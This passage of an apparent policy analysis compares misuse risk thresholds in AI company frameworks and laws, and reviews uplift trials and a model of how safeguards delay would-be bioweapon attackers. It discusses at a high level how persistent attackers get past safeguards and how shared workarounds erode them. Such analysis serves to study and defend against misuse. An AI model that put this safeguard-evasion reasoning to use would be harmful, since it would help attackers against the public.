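Their advice is more cautious than their argument. They say a company should use its risk threshold to help set a capability threshold, and then rely mainly on capability tests. If an estimate exceeds the risk threshold, the company might have to notify its board or run more tests, but it need not stop automatically. It may even keep a capability threshold that its own estimates show to be too loose, if the benefits are substantial or it has good reason to think the estimates unreliable. This exception removes much of the benefit of committing in advance, because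 a company under commercial pressure can nearly always find a reason to distrust an unwelcome estimate. It would be safer to let the company tighten a capability threshold on its own but require outside approval to keep one that looks too loose.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives two reasons for doubt besides the missing records. AI may fail in unprecedented ways, and its effects depend on interactions between people and technology that are hard to model. The Forum therefore favours capability thresholds for now, as a compromise, but concedes that these alone may not account for how people will use a system after release.

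One reply is that capability thresholds depend on the same missing data. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticises these thresholds because they mainly show that harm is possible and often neglect outside factors such as the threat landscape. Since a capability threshold already implies a tolerance for risk, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends stating that tolerance as a probability and a severity, rather than promising only an "acceptable" level, as one framework does.

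Raman and colleagues also reply that thresholds should be "good, not perfect", with margins of safety to allow for uncertainty, though they accept that estimates for rare catastrophes may give a very broad range and no clear line. The size of the margin determines who bears the consequences of that uncertainty, because a wider margin protects the public from more harmful models but also delays some harmless ones.

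The strength of the Forum's objection also depends on the field. Anterola and colleagues could start from an estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion in damage worldwide each year, although the 90% confidence interval is wide, from $100 billion to $1 trillion. There is no comparable estimate to start from for catastrophic biological attacks.

In practice the two sides are fairly close. Both would have companies rely mainly on capability tests today, and the Forum expects risk thresholds to become more useful if estimates improve. They still disagree about whether a company should commit to a rough number in the meantime. The case for committing is stronger, as long as the company also states its assumptions, because outsiders can argue that a guess of 200 attackers is too low only if the company has written it down.

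### When rare extremes dominate

Expected harm is hardest to trust for a service like B, because it depends on one small probability. No century of records would average the true figure of 1,000 deaths a year. There is a 99% chance that the records would contain no attack and average zero, and otherwise they would average at least 100,000.

The probability therefore has to come from judgement. Suppose that four experts put it at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. Expected deaths then range from 10,000 a year down to ten. The combined estimate varies almost ninefold depending on how the opinions are averaged. The arithmetic mean of the four probabilities gives about 2,800 deaths a year, with the most pessimistic expert's estimate accounting for 90% of the total. The geometric mean, which gives each expert's order of magnitude equal weight, gives about 320.

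A tail measure does not solve this, although it concentrates on extremes. B's CVaR is 100 times its expected harm, so it ranges from 1,000 to a million across the same four experts. The 99% quantile is stable but useless, because it is zero whichever expert is right.

A separate difficulty is that expected harm can depend heavily on the size of the largest possible attack. Suppose the F-N curve follows a power law, with F(N) proportional to N⁻ᵃ. Each tenfold band of severity (100 to 1,000 deaths, 1,000 to 10,000 and so on) then contributes 10¹⁻ᵃ times as much expected harm as the band below it. If *a* is 2, each band adds a tenth as much as the last, and small crimes account for most of the total. If *a* is 1, every band adds the same amount, so the total depends on the highest band the analyst includes. If *a* is 0.5, each band adds about three times as much as the last, and the top one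 supplies roughly two-thirds of the total. Deaths cannot exceed the world's population, but that limit is far beyond any data on attacks.

Some people would object to using expected deaths as the measure even if the probabilities were known with certainty. Killing 10 million people at once could bring down governments and hospitals, and so do more damage than the same number of separate murders. That is a good reason to count those further losses in *L*, and expected harm can include them. HSE takes a stricter view, that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk however small the likelihood. Applied literally to general-purpose AI, this view would rule out almost everything, since any capable model has some tiny chance of contributing to a catastrophe.

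A workable compromise is to report the expected harm from the most severe band separately, along with the full range of probability estimates, and to apply a limit to the upper end of that range. Koessler and colleagues likewise think it prudent to allow a larger margin when the harm is more consequential or irreversible.

### Matching the measure to the harm

For diffuse harms, the developer should limit the expected harm of the whole deployment. When thousands of people commit small crimes independently, the yearly total is fairly steady, so the developer can check the estimate against a few years of good records. The developer can also divide the limit among users or groups of users. An F-N limit that starts at 50 deaths would be useless here, because service A would meet it.

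For concentrated harms, it is better to limit the yearly frequency of attacks at or above a stated severity. That severity might be taken from the law; California's, for example, refers to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The frequencies for different attackers can be added together, so the developer can divide the limit among the attackers it expects. Service B would pass if the only limit were 1 in 5,000 a year for attacks causing at least 50 deaths, so the developer needs at least one more, much stricter limit at a higher severity, such as a million deaths.

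CVaR, unlike the quantile, is useful as a second check on concentrated harms because it shows whether attackers are likely to succeed together. In the example with 200 attackers, it rose from about 4,400 to 100,000 when one flaw let everyone through, while expected harm and the frequency of attacks did not change. A scenario that could become catastrophic in either way, such as cyberattacks on companies, needs limits on both expected harm and frequency.

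All of these limits also need a time period. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months may suit a company's business cycle, but point out that developing a biological weapon may take several years. A limit on deaths within the year of release would exclude deaths caused by an attacker who gets help from this year's model and strikes three years later. The developer can avoid this by counting the expected harm in the year the model gives the help.

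## What current company policies and laws count

A complete misuse limit specifies whose acts count, over what period, against what baseline and at what severity. None of the six rules compared here specifies all four, and nearly all omit the period.

Three of the six are company policies, which change often. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in version 3.3 of its policy, dated 26 May (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and did not change that threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but it does not appear to have released a replacement since. The Google DeepMind wording below comes from the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework,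 from September 2025.

The other three come from governments. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Rule | Whose act counts | Period | Baseline | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical training | None | None stated | "Catastrophic", no figure |
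| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team that lacks a world-leading specialist | None | The best AI models of 2023 | COVID-19 or worse |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High level | A novice with basic technical training | None | Tools available in 2021 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical level | The model itself, once it has the right tools | None | None stated | As above |
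| Google DeepMind, weapons | Actors with low to medium resources | None | Implied by "additional" harm, but undated | "Severe scale", no figure |
| California, SB 53 | Anyone, but only within one incident | None | Public information from sources other than AI models | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion |
| New York, RAISE Act | Close to California's | None | Close to California's | Close to California's |
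| EU Code of Practice | Anyone, with the number of users and attackers as factors | The model's whole life | None fixed | A significant impact on the EU market, no figure |

Anthropic's severity level for novel weapons is more than 100,000 times California's, because it uses COVID-19, which killed millions of people, as a benchmark. An attack that killed 500 people would be a catastrophe under California's law but would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

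### Help to a kind of attacker

Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds mostly describe how much a model helps a certain kind of person. A model crosses Anthropic's first weapons threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The second, CB-2, concerns teams with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities. A model crosses it if such a team could use the model in place of a specialist they would otherwise have to recruit from perhaps a few hundred people in the world.

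An earlier threshold, which Anthropic added in March 2025, referred instead to moderately resourced state programmes. There are presumably more well-funded teams than state weapons programmes, so the change of actor also changes how many attackers might benefit, though neither version gives a number.

Anthropic has at times considered roughly how many people might misuse a model when deciding which protections to require, even though its threshold described a single attacker. In May 2025, it decided that its security standard for models with dangerous weapons knowledge need not protect against sophisticated insiders. It explained that it feared large numbers of users having unguarded access to a model, and that the few employees able to steal one hardly affected the risk.

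The policy's industry-wide recommendations have the same gap. At the CB-1 level, Anthropic wants developers to make a strong argument that individual users and small teams will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". The hypothetical model in the opening example adds one in a million to each attacker's chance of success. It would arguably meet this standard even on the larger service, where it adds 1,000 expected deaths a year.

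Anthropic does have to consider the total in its Risk Reports, which it must publish every three to six months. The reports cover all its public models and must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, for each threat and overall. On its website, Anthropic says these reports quantify risk across all deployed models, but the policy requires only reasoning and conclusions, so a report can comply without giving an expected number of deaths.

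Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two products released on 1 September. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, for vetted users, are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic judged that the model had CB-1 capabilities and, "with some uncertainty", that it fell short of the CB-2 threshold. Because this judgment applies to both deployments, the developer has to account for their very different users when it chooses the safeguards.

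The policy also does not state what test result would cross a threshold. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will be decisive. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the next release in November, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the new model did not reach CB-2 but asks what higher number would have triggered it. Graders in one exercise estimated that participants would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Without a stated limit, readers cannot tell whether 15 days is close to the threshold.

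Anthropic's policy has no separate misuse threshold for cyberattacks, meaning it sets no level at which the harm would be too great. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund note that the February 2026 rewrite removed radiological and nuclear risks, as well as references to cyber operations, which had been under assessment but were not a formal category. They suggest that Anthropic may no longer expect these risks to lead to catastrophe. The company still tests and restricts cyber capabilities.

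OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Its High level for biology concerns how much a model helps a novice beyond what unlimited access to 2021 tools would. Its Critical level for cybersecurity concerns what a model can do without a human attacker. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that Astra reached this level because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

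The High level for cyber comes closer to counting volume, since a model can reach it by removing bottlenecks that keep attackers from scaling up their operations. But OpenAI tracks a category only if its severe harms would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Losses that build up over thousands of small frauds would probably not meet that condition, however large the total.

### Additional expected harm

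Google DeepMind's thresholds for misuse refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale". For weapons, a model reaches the threshold if, in the company's reference scenarios, it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause such harm. Expected harm depends on how many people try, so this wording is the closest of the three to a limit on a whole deployment.

A threshold for severe harm can be read in two ways. The first reading counts only severe outcomes, and the test is whether the model makes them more likely. The second adds up all the expected harm, and the test is whether the total is severe. Suppose a model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of an attack that kills a million people, which is 100 expected deaths a year. Under the first reading, this risk counts because the attack would be severe. Under the second, it counts only if 100 deaths a year is a severe total.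 If a service's users kill 1,000 people a year in separate attacks that each kill one person, the first reading counts none of those deaths and the second counts all of them.

Google DeepMind could settle this by defining the phrase in a sentence and giving a number. Until it does, outsiders cannot use the phrase to check a decision, and the company will in practice have to rely on tests of what a model can do, much as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

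### What a single-incident test leaves out

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in property damage or loss, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human supervision to carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

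The test works well for concentrated harm, since one engineered epidemic would easily exceed 50 deaths. Diffuse harm can fail to meet the definition however large the total grows. If 100,000 criminals each used a model to steal an extra $20,000 in a year, victims would lose $2 billion, twice the legal threshold, but the largest single incident would be $20,000. A thousand separate murders a year with a model's help would not count either, nor would 20 attacks the size of the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people.

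Human involvement can also exclude a harm from the definition. In the espionage campaign Anthropic reported in 2025, people chose the targets and approved the main steps. A similar operation might not qualify even if it caused more than a billion dollars in damage, because a court could find that the model had meaningful supervision.

It is also unclear where one incident ends. A piece of malicious software that spread to 10,000 companies would probably count as one incident. If 1,000 unconnected criminals used the same weakness in a model's safeguards during the same week, a lawyer could argue that this was one incident or many.

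There is still a decent case for the test. Investigators can reconstruct one incident and trace the model's part in it, but for 100,000 frauds someone would have to estimate how many would have happened anyway. Criminal law still applies to each fraud. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish frameworks explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. It does not ban models above a given level of risk, and it does not stop developers from including diffuse harms in their frameworks. The danger is that a developer will treat the legal definition as a full list of what it has to estimate.

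The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined critical harm as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Later amendments brought the definition close to California's, so the act leaves out much the same harms.

### Europe's broader definition

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk partly by a model's reach and partly by effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It does not require the harm to arise from one incident. The Code of Practice names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Its factors to consider include the number of users and the likely number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors.

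Those are the inputs for estimating a whole deployment's risk, and the two American laws contain nothing comparable. But signatories choose their own criteria for acceptable risk. They must define risk tiers by model capabilities, and may add risk estimates. A company could therefore discuss its number of users at length and then judge whether the risk is acceptable by a capability threshold that doesn't depend on that number.

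Some companies now keep a separate document for legal purposes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for the Code's four risks and a section on deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable. Anthropic's own policy uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. Its separate Frontier Compliance Framework covers statutory definitions like California's. An attack that killed 60 people could therefore be catastrophic under the compliance framework but not under Anthropic's own policy.

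In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, that the compliance framework is weaker than the main policy and has no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses internally. Keeping two documents is defensible if the company wants to hold itself to more than the law requires, but outsiders then have to check which one governs a given decision.

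### Whether any company states a tolerance

In December 2025, the French research organisation SaferAI scored twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. All twelve scored below 25% on defining risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept. Their thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

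Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. SaferAI calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk, the part that includes tolerance. Companies could improve their governance a good deal by adopting each other's practices, but few of those practices would help them with tolerance.

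SaferAI measured company policies against a framework that one of the assessors, Siméon Campos, had helped write, based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A low percentage therefore shows distance from SaferAI's own ideal. The scores also reflect whether a commitment appears in the text, which may differ from what a company does. The finding on tolerance is more reliable than the overall ranking, since anyone can check a company's policy for a number.

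The assessment predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy, but the new version doesn't include a number either. Anthropic still describes overall levels of risk in words. In August 2026, for example, it raised its rating of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

The law may even discourage precision. SaferAI notes that California can fine a developer up to a million dollars for violating its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A prosecutor can test a company's promise of no more than one added attack in 1,000 years, but not a promise of "acceptable" risk.

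That raises the question of who should choose the number. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* calls for verifiable, enforceable thresholds, drawing on an Oxford survey of 166 experts. Experts can help judge whether a threshold can be measured, but they have less authority on how much danger the public should have to accept. Anthropic thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. For now, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision in most cases.

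Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has since gone further, proposing that regulators be able to block releases, and even internal training, where they find the risk unacceptable (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Such a regulator would need its own answer to the four questions, because "unacceptable" is as vague in a statute as it is in a company policy.

### Clauses about competitors

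All three companies allow themselves to take competitors into account. Anthropic uses the term "marginal risk analysis" for arguing that its own systems add relatively little to the risks that other AI systems pose anyway. The baseline then includes every model rivals have released.

Anthropic has given itself more room to relax its commitments over time, according to Williams and Freund. The 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version allowed it to lower its protections if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised to keep its present protections whatever others do, but it commits to stronger ones only if competitors have them or if it has a clear lead.

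Under Anthropic's current policy, if the company finds that AI systems across the industry pose a high absolute risk and relies partly on a marginal argument to justify going ahead, it must publish how its models and protections compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also set out the benefits of going ahead and what it has done to press for regulation. When the argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve.

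The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided overall risk does not rise. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes a company statement that OpenAI would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly admit the adjustment and keep its safeguards "more protective". Google DeepMind says more loosely that whether it adopts its protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

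Anthropic argues for such clauses on the grounds that total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company pauses while others continue, it says, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund add that when crossing a threshold obliges a company to stop or to pay for very costly protections, the company has a reason to deny that its model has crossed it. They were rather negative about the change at first but became more favourable, because they prefer an open admission of limits to a promise the company would not keep.

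They also see drawbacks. A pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have pushed governments to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then defends the release will not have the same effect. SaferAI worries that companies that measure themselves against each other could weaken their standards together.

A simple example supports SaferAI's worry. In this example, five companies have equally capable models, whose misuse causes a total of 100 expected deaths a year. If one company withdrew its model, attackers would switch to the other four and expected deaths would stay near 100. Each company's marginal contribution is close to zero, so all five would stay under a marginal limit of ten deaths a year. But if all five withdrew their models, the 100 expected deaths would be prevented. A regulator could not work out that total from the five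 marginal figures, because they add up to almost zero.

The same example also supports Anthropic, though. A single company that withdraws saves almost nobody and loses its revenue and influence. The strength of this argument depends on how easily attackers can switch to another model. If one model is clearly better than the rest, or its rivals have stronger safeguards, withdrawing it could prevent many of the deaths. A marginal argument is therefore least convincing when the leading company makes it, and Anthropic's policy partly reflects this. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if no competitor is close and the company cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

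"Highly capable" here means a model that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. A model could fall short of this very demanding condition and still greatly help someone build a biological weapon.

California's SB 53 uses a narrower baseline than the companies do. It excludes harm from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form, but only if the source, such as a textbook, is not a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained general-purpose model. A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same one.

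The clauses still allow a company to act alone. In late 2026, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its security and safety work, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The example is modest because six weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause the old policy implied.

Marginal risk is useful for deciding whether a company's withdrawal would help, but it makes a poor limit. A company that uses it should also state the expected harm from its own service, without subtracting the harm rivals' models would have caused, and compare that figure with a limit that doesn't change when a competitor releases a more dangerous model. If each of the five companies in the example had to keep its own figure below 10, the total would stay below 50. This requires the companies to agree on a limit, which is one reason Anterola and colleagues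 propose common thresholds.

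## Estimating how much the model helps one attacker

Most of the limits discussed so far depend on an attacker's uplift from the model. Nobody can measure this directly, because doing so would mean letting people attempt mass murder. Researchers instead give volunteers harmless tasks that resemble parts of an attack. They then have to use the volunteers' results to estimate the uplift for attackers, who may work for much longer and face safeguards.

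### What an uplift trial measures

In an uplift trial, researchers recruit people about as skilled as the attacker they have in mind and randomly split them into two groups. One group gets an AI model and the internet, the other gets only the internet, and both attempt the same task. The difference between their success rates is the estimated uplift for that kind of person, task and time limit. Information that anyone could find with a search engine doesn't add to this estimate, because both groups can find it.

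Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend a third condition, in which the model does the task alone. If it does as well alone as with a person, the person may just be passing on its answers. They propose reporting uplift as the ratio of the assisted success rate to the unassisted one, which allows comparison between very different tasks. When nobody succeeds unaided, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a sign that the model needs the closest scrutiny.

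A ratio is a poor basis for a misuse threshold, though, because the same ratio can describe very different increases in the chance of success. Koessler and colleagues gave this reason for stating increases in absolute terms. Over 1,000 attempts, a fivefold rise from 0.1% to 0.5% adds four successes, while a fivefold rise from 5% to 25% adds 200. If the chance is zero without the model, the ratio is infinite whether the model raises it to one in a billion or one in two. Researchers should publish the success rates with and without the model, so that readers can calculate the difference.

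### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Active Site, a nonprofit, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks they worked on five tasks that together imitate rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. They had an equipped laboratory and materials, some of them irrelevant, but no protocols. Their only training was in safety, plus a short course on using AI.

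Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off, so refusals are unlikely to explain the result.

The AI group did better on some partial measures. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of the AI group reached the step. After finding that so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A developer who took the stricter of Raman and colleagues' two options, and used the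 upper end of the interval, would plan for AI making success 2.62 times as likely.

That figure is for one task, and an attack consists of many. If three independent tasks each became 1.42 times as likely to succeed, completing all three would be almost 2.9 times as likely. But in the same statistical model, the ratio for the actual core sequence was only 1.32, so help on separate tasks does not always compound. A real attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join the steps together, which the trial left out.

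### What a null result can rule out

The success rates of 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it do not rule out that AI helped. By a standard approximation, the counts are compatible with anything from AI lowering the success rate by about ten percentage points to raising it by about seven. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because far fewer people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

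Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety trials should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. Researchers would first decide the smallest uplift that matters, such as a fivefold increase, and recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. If they detected no uplift, they would run an equivalence test to check whether any uplift falls within limits set beforehand.

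The Active Site trial is fairly reassuring about mid-2025 models by the fivefold standard, because the 95% interval for completing the core sequence runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's rate. But fivefold would be a lax standard for a service with many attackers. If 10,000 attackers each had a 1% chance of success, doubling that chance would add 100 successful attacks. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% with the power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, a trial would need about 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as Active Site had.

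The models are a more serious limitation, because all of them are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, gives a specific reason to expect more from newer models. It found that only 29 people in the AI group began laboratory work on one of the core tasks with a combination of components and a method that could have worked. The original analysis had counted 56 as having chosen the right components, a choice they could make entirely on a computer, but many of them had requested several components and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from a model. Because only 12 of the 56 completed the task, the original count made clumsy laboratory work look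 like the main obstacle.

On that count, up to 41% succeeded at the hands-on part (12 of 29), about double the 21% from the original count. The 29 may have been more careful than the rest, so the rate for everyone could be lower. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. If all 60 people who requested materials had received good advice and then done as well as the 29, about 25 would have completed the task. This calculation is optimistic and covers only one of the three core tasks.

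No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have been published. One of the Active Site trial's organisers, writing for the AI evaluation group METR (2026), puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million and notes that four new frontier models came out while it was running. He proposes a large trial every six months, with quicker tests for each model in between. This schedule would suit a model behind an API, where the provider could tighten its safeguards after a bad result, but not a model with open weights.

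METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people tried to make a piece of AI training software run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot measures uplift as time saved, which is useful for estimating what an attacker could do in a month or a year. However, it did not test misuse, and it compared two models with each other rather than with working without AI.

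### Why benchmarks give a higher figure

Most safety decisions still rely on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. Benchmarks are quick to run on a new model, and they suggest far more uplift than the laboratory trial did. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores.

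The models came from the same generation as Active Site's, and some were the same, including OpenAI's o3. Newer models therefore can't explain why one study found a large effect and the other a small one. But one ratio measures the accuracy of answers, and the other measures the completion of physical tasks.

The Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong, shows how much can depend on the user. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, experts averaged 22% and novices with AI 28%, while the latest models scored 55 to 61% alone. Some of the gap between the novices and the models alone is due to the latter being newer models, but Zhang and colleagues also found that models often did better alone than novices did with their help.

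Hong and colleagues suggest that novices don't know which questions to ask and can't recognise a wrong answer. Experts write the benchmark questions in precise technical language, so a high score may be better evidence of what the model can do for an expert than for a novice. The novices in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. Heavier users of AI were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more prompting alone would probably not have closed the gap.

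A trial's estimate of uplift can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. Where users' skill with the model limits uplift, uplift can increase after release if users get better at prompting or someone builds software that prompts the model for them. METR gives this as a reason why trials may understate what a model can do outside the laboratory.

Benchmark designers are trying to make their tests more like real laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI released 100 routine tasks, described in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, because it thought benchmarks based on images chosen for scientific papers might miss the ambiguity of everyday results. The new tasks still test the model by itself, so they can't show how much it helps a person. Red teaming, in which testers try to draw out dangerous answers, has a similar limitation. Vaccaro and colleagues complain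 that testers usually stop once the harmful content appears, without checking whether anyone could use it.

They propose using past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and running new trials only as spot checks or when the prediction exceeds a set level. This is a reasonable aim, but there are still very few trials that show how benchmark scores relate to uplift. A formula based on computer tasks alone would probably have predicted much more uplift than Active Site found.

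### Adding time and persistence

A trial measures success within a fixed period. Active Site's participants had at most 156 hours, about a month of full-time work, and the organisers paid them to keep coming. Attackers decide when to give up, and some may continue for a year.

The uplift model in Clymer and colleagues' paper takes this into account. It concerns novices, defined as individuals with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The developer needs four estimates for such people:

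1. The chance of success without the model after time *t*, written p_none(t). Threat experts supply this curve.
2. The chance of success with an unprotected model after time *t*, written p_pre(t). Experts estimate it from capability tests.
3. The share of attackers who will give each amount of time, written f(t). This also comes from experts.
4. The extra time that safeguards cost an attacker who wants *r* harmful requests answered, written E(r). The developer measures this with a red team.

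The developer then applies the formula for added risk from the opening section, which needs the average chance of success with the safeguarded model and without any model. Each average is:

∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral weights the chance of success after each length of time by the share of attackers who give that much time. (The paper prints p_pre in the no-model formula, but its own definitions call for p_none.)

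Safeguards enter the calculation as a delay. If an attacker makes *Q* harmful requests a day, then *r* requests take r/Q days with an unprotected model. With safeguards, the attacker reaches the same chance of success later:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

For example, an attacker who needs 60 answers and makes two requests a day would finish in 30 days. If getting past the safeguards adds a total of 30 days, the attacker has the same chance of success on day 60 as they would have had on day 30 without safeguards. An attacker who gives up before day 60 never gets all the answers.

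### A toy case with 100 attackers

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 100 people attempt an attack. Ninety will each spend a month on it, and ten will each spend a year. The safeguards take up one month of each attacker's time.

| Situation | Chance for each of the 90 | Chance for each of the 10 | Expected successes among all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.1% | 1% | 0.19 |
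| Unprotected model | 0.5% | 4% | 0.85 |
| Model with safeguards | 0.1% | 3.7% | 0.46 |

The 90 have no time left after a month of delay, so they do no better than they would unaided. The ten still have 11 months. If the chance of success with the unprotected model rises steadily from 0.5% after one month to 4% after 12, it is about 3.7% after 11.

The unprotected model adds 0.66 expected successes (0.85 − 0.19), and the safeguards cut this to 0.27. A developer could truthfully report that the safeguards remove about 60% of the added risk, but they remove all of it for the 90 attackers and only about a tenth for the other ten. The remaining uplift averages 0.27 percentage points per attacker, but 90 attackers gain nothing and ten gain about 2.7 points each.

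The average can mislead even more if the safeguards are better. Suppose safeguards delay each attacker by three months. The ten would still have nine months of help and about a 3% chance of success each, so together they would add 0.2 expected successes compared with having no model. The delay would have to exceed nine months before they were better off working alone. But a developer who pictured one typical attacker, with the average 2.1 months of help, would conclude that this person gives up before getting past the safeguards and that the model adds no risk.

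A developer should therefore estimate uplift separately for each level of attacker persistence. A test on typical users or a month-long trial mainly covers attackers whom the safeguards already stop.

The toy case departs from the published formula only in assuming that the 90 abandon the model at once and work unaided. Taken literally, the formula gives them no chance of success, because they spend their whole month on the safeguards. Real attackers can't know in advance how long the safeguards will delay them, so some will waste weeks on the attempt and do worse than the table shows.

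### What the model assumes about attackers

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with "highly uncertain parameters". They admit that some of its six assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious inputs. They assume that causing large-scale harm takes at least two weeks, that the number of attempts is fixed, that attempts are independent, and that the AI model matters only through its effect on how long an attacker needs. They also assume that attackers make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards, and gain nothing from exceeding a fixed number of requests a day.

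Several of these could make the estimate too low. A model might help an attacker cause more deaths per success as well as save time. If each answer took days of effort to get, an attacker would probably ask only the most valuable questions. The formula also adds the whole delay to the rest of the work, as if all other work stopped while the attacker dealt with the safeguards. An attacker who practised laboratory skills in the meantime would lose less than the full month.

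The independence assumption also fails if attackers share what they learn. If one of the ten found a way past the safeguards and published it, the delay for the other nine might shrink from a month to a day, and expected successes would rise back to almost 0.85.

### Expert guesses about persistence

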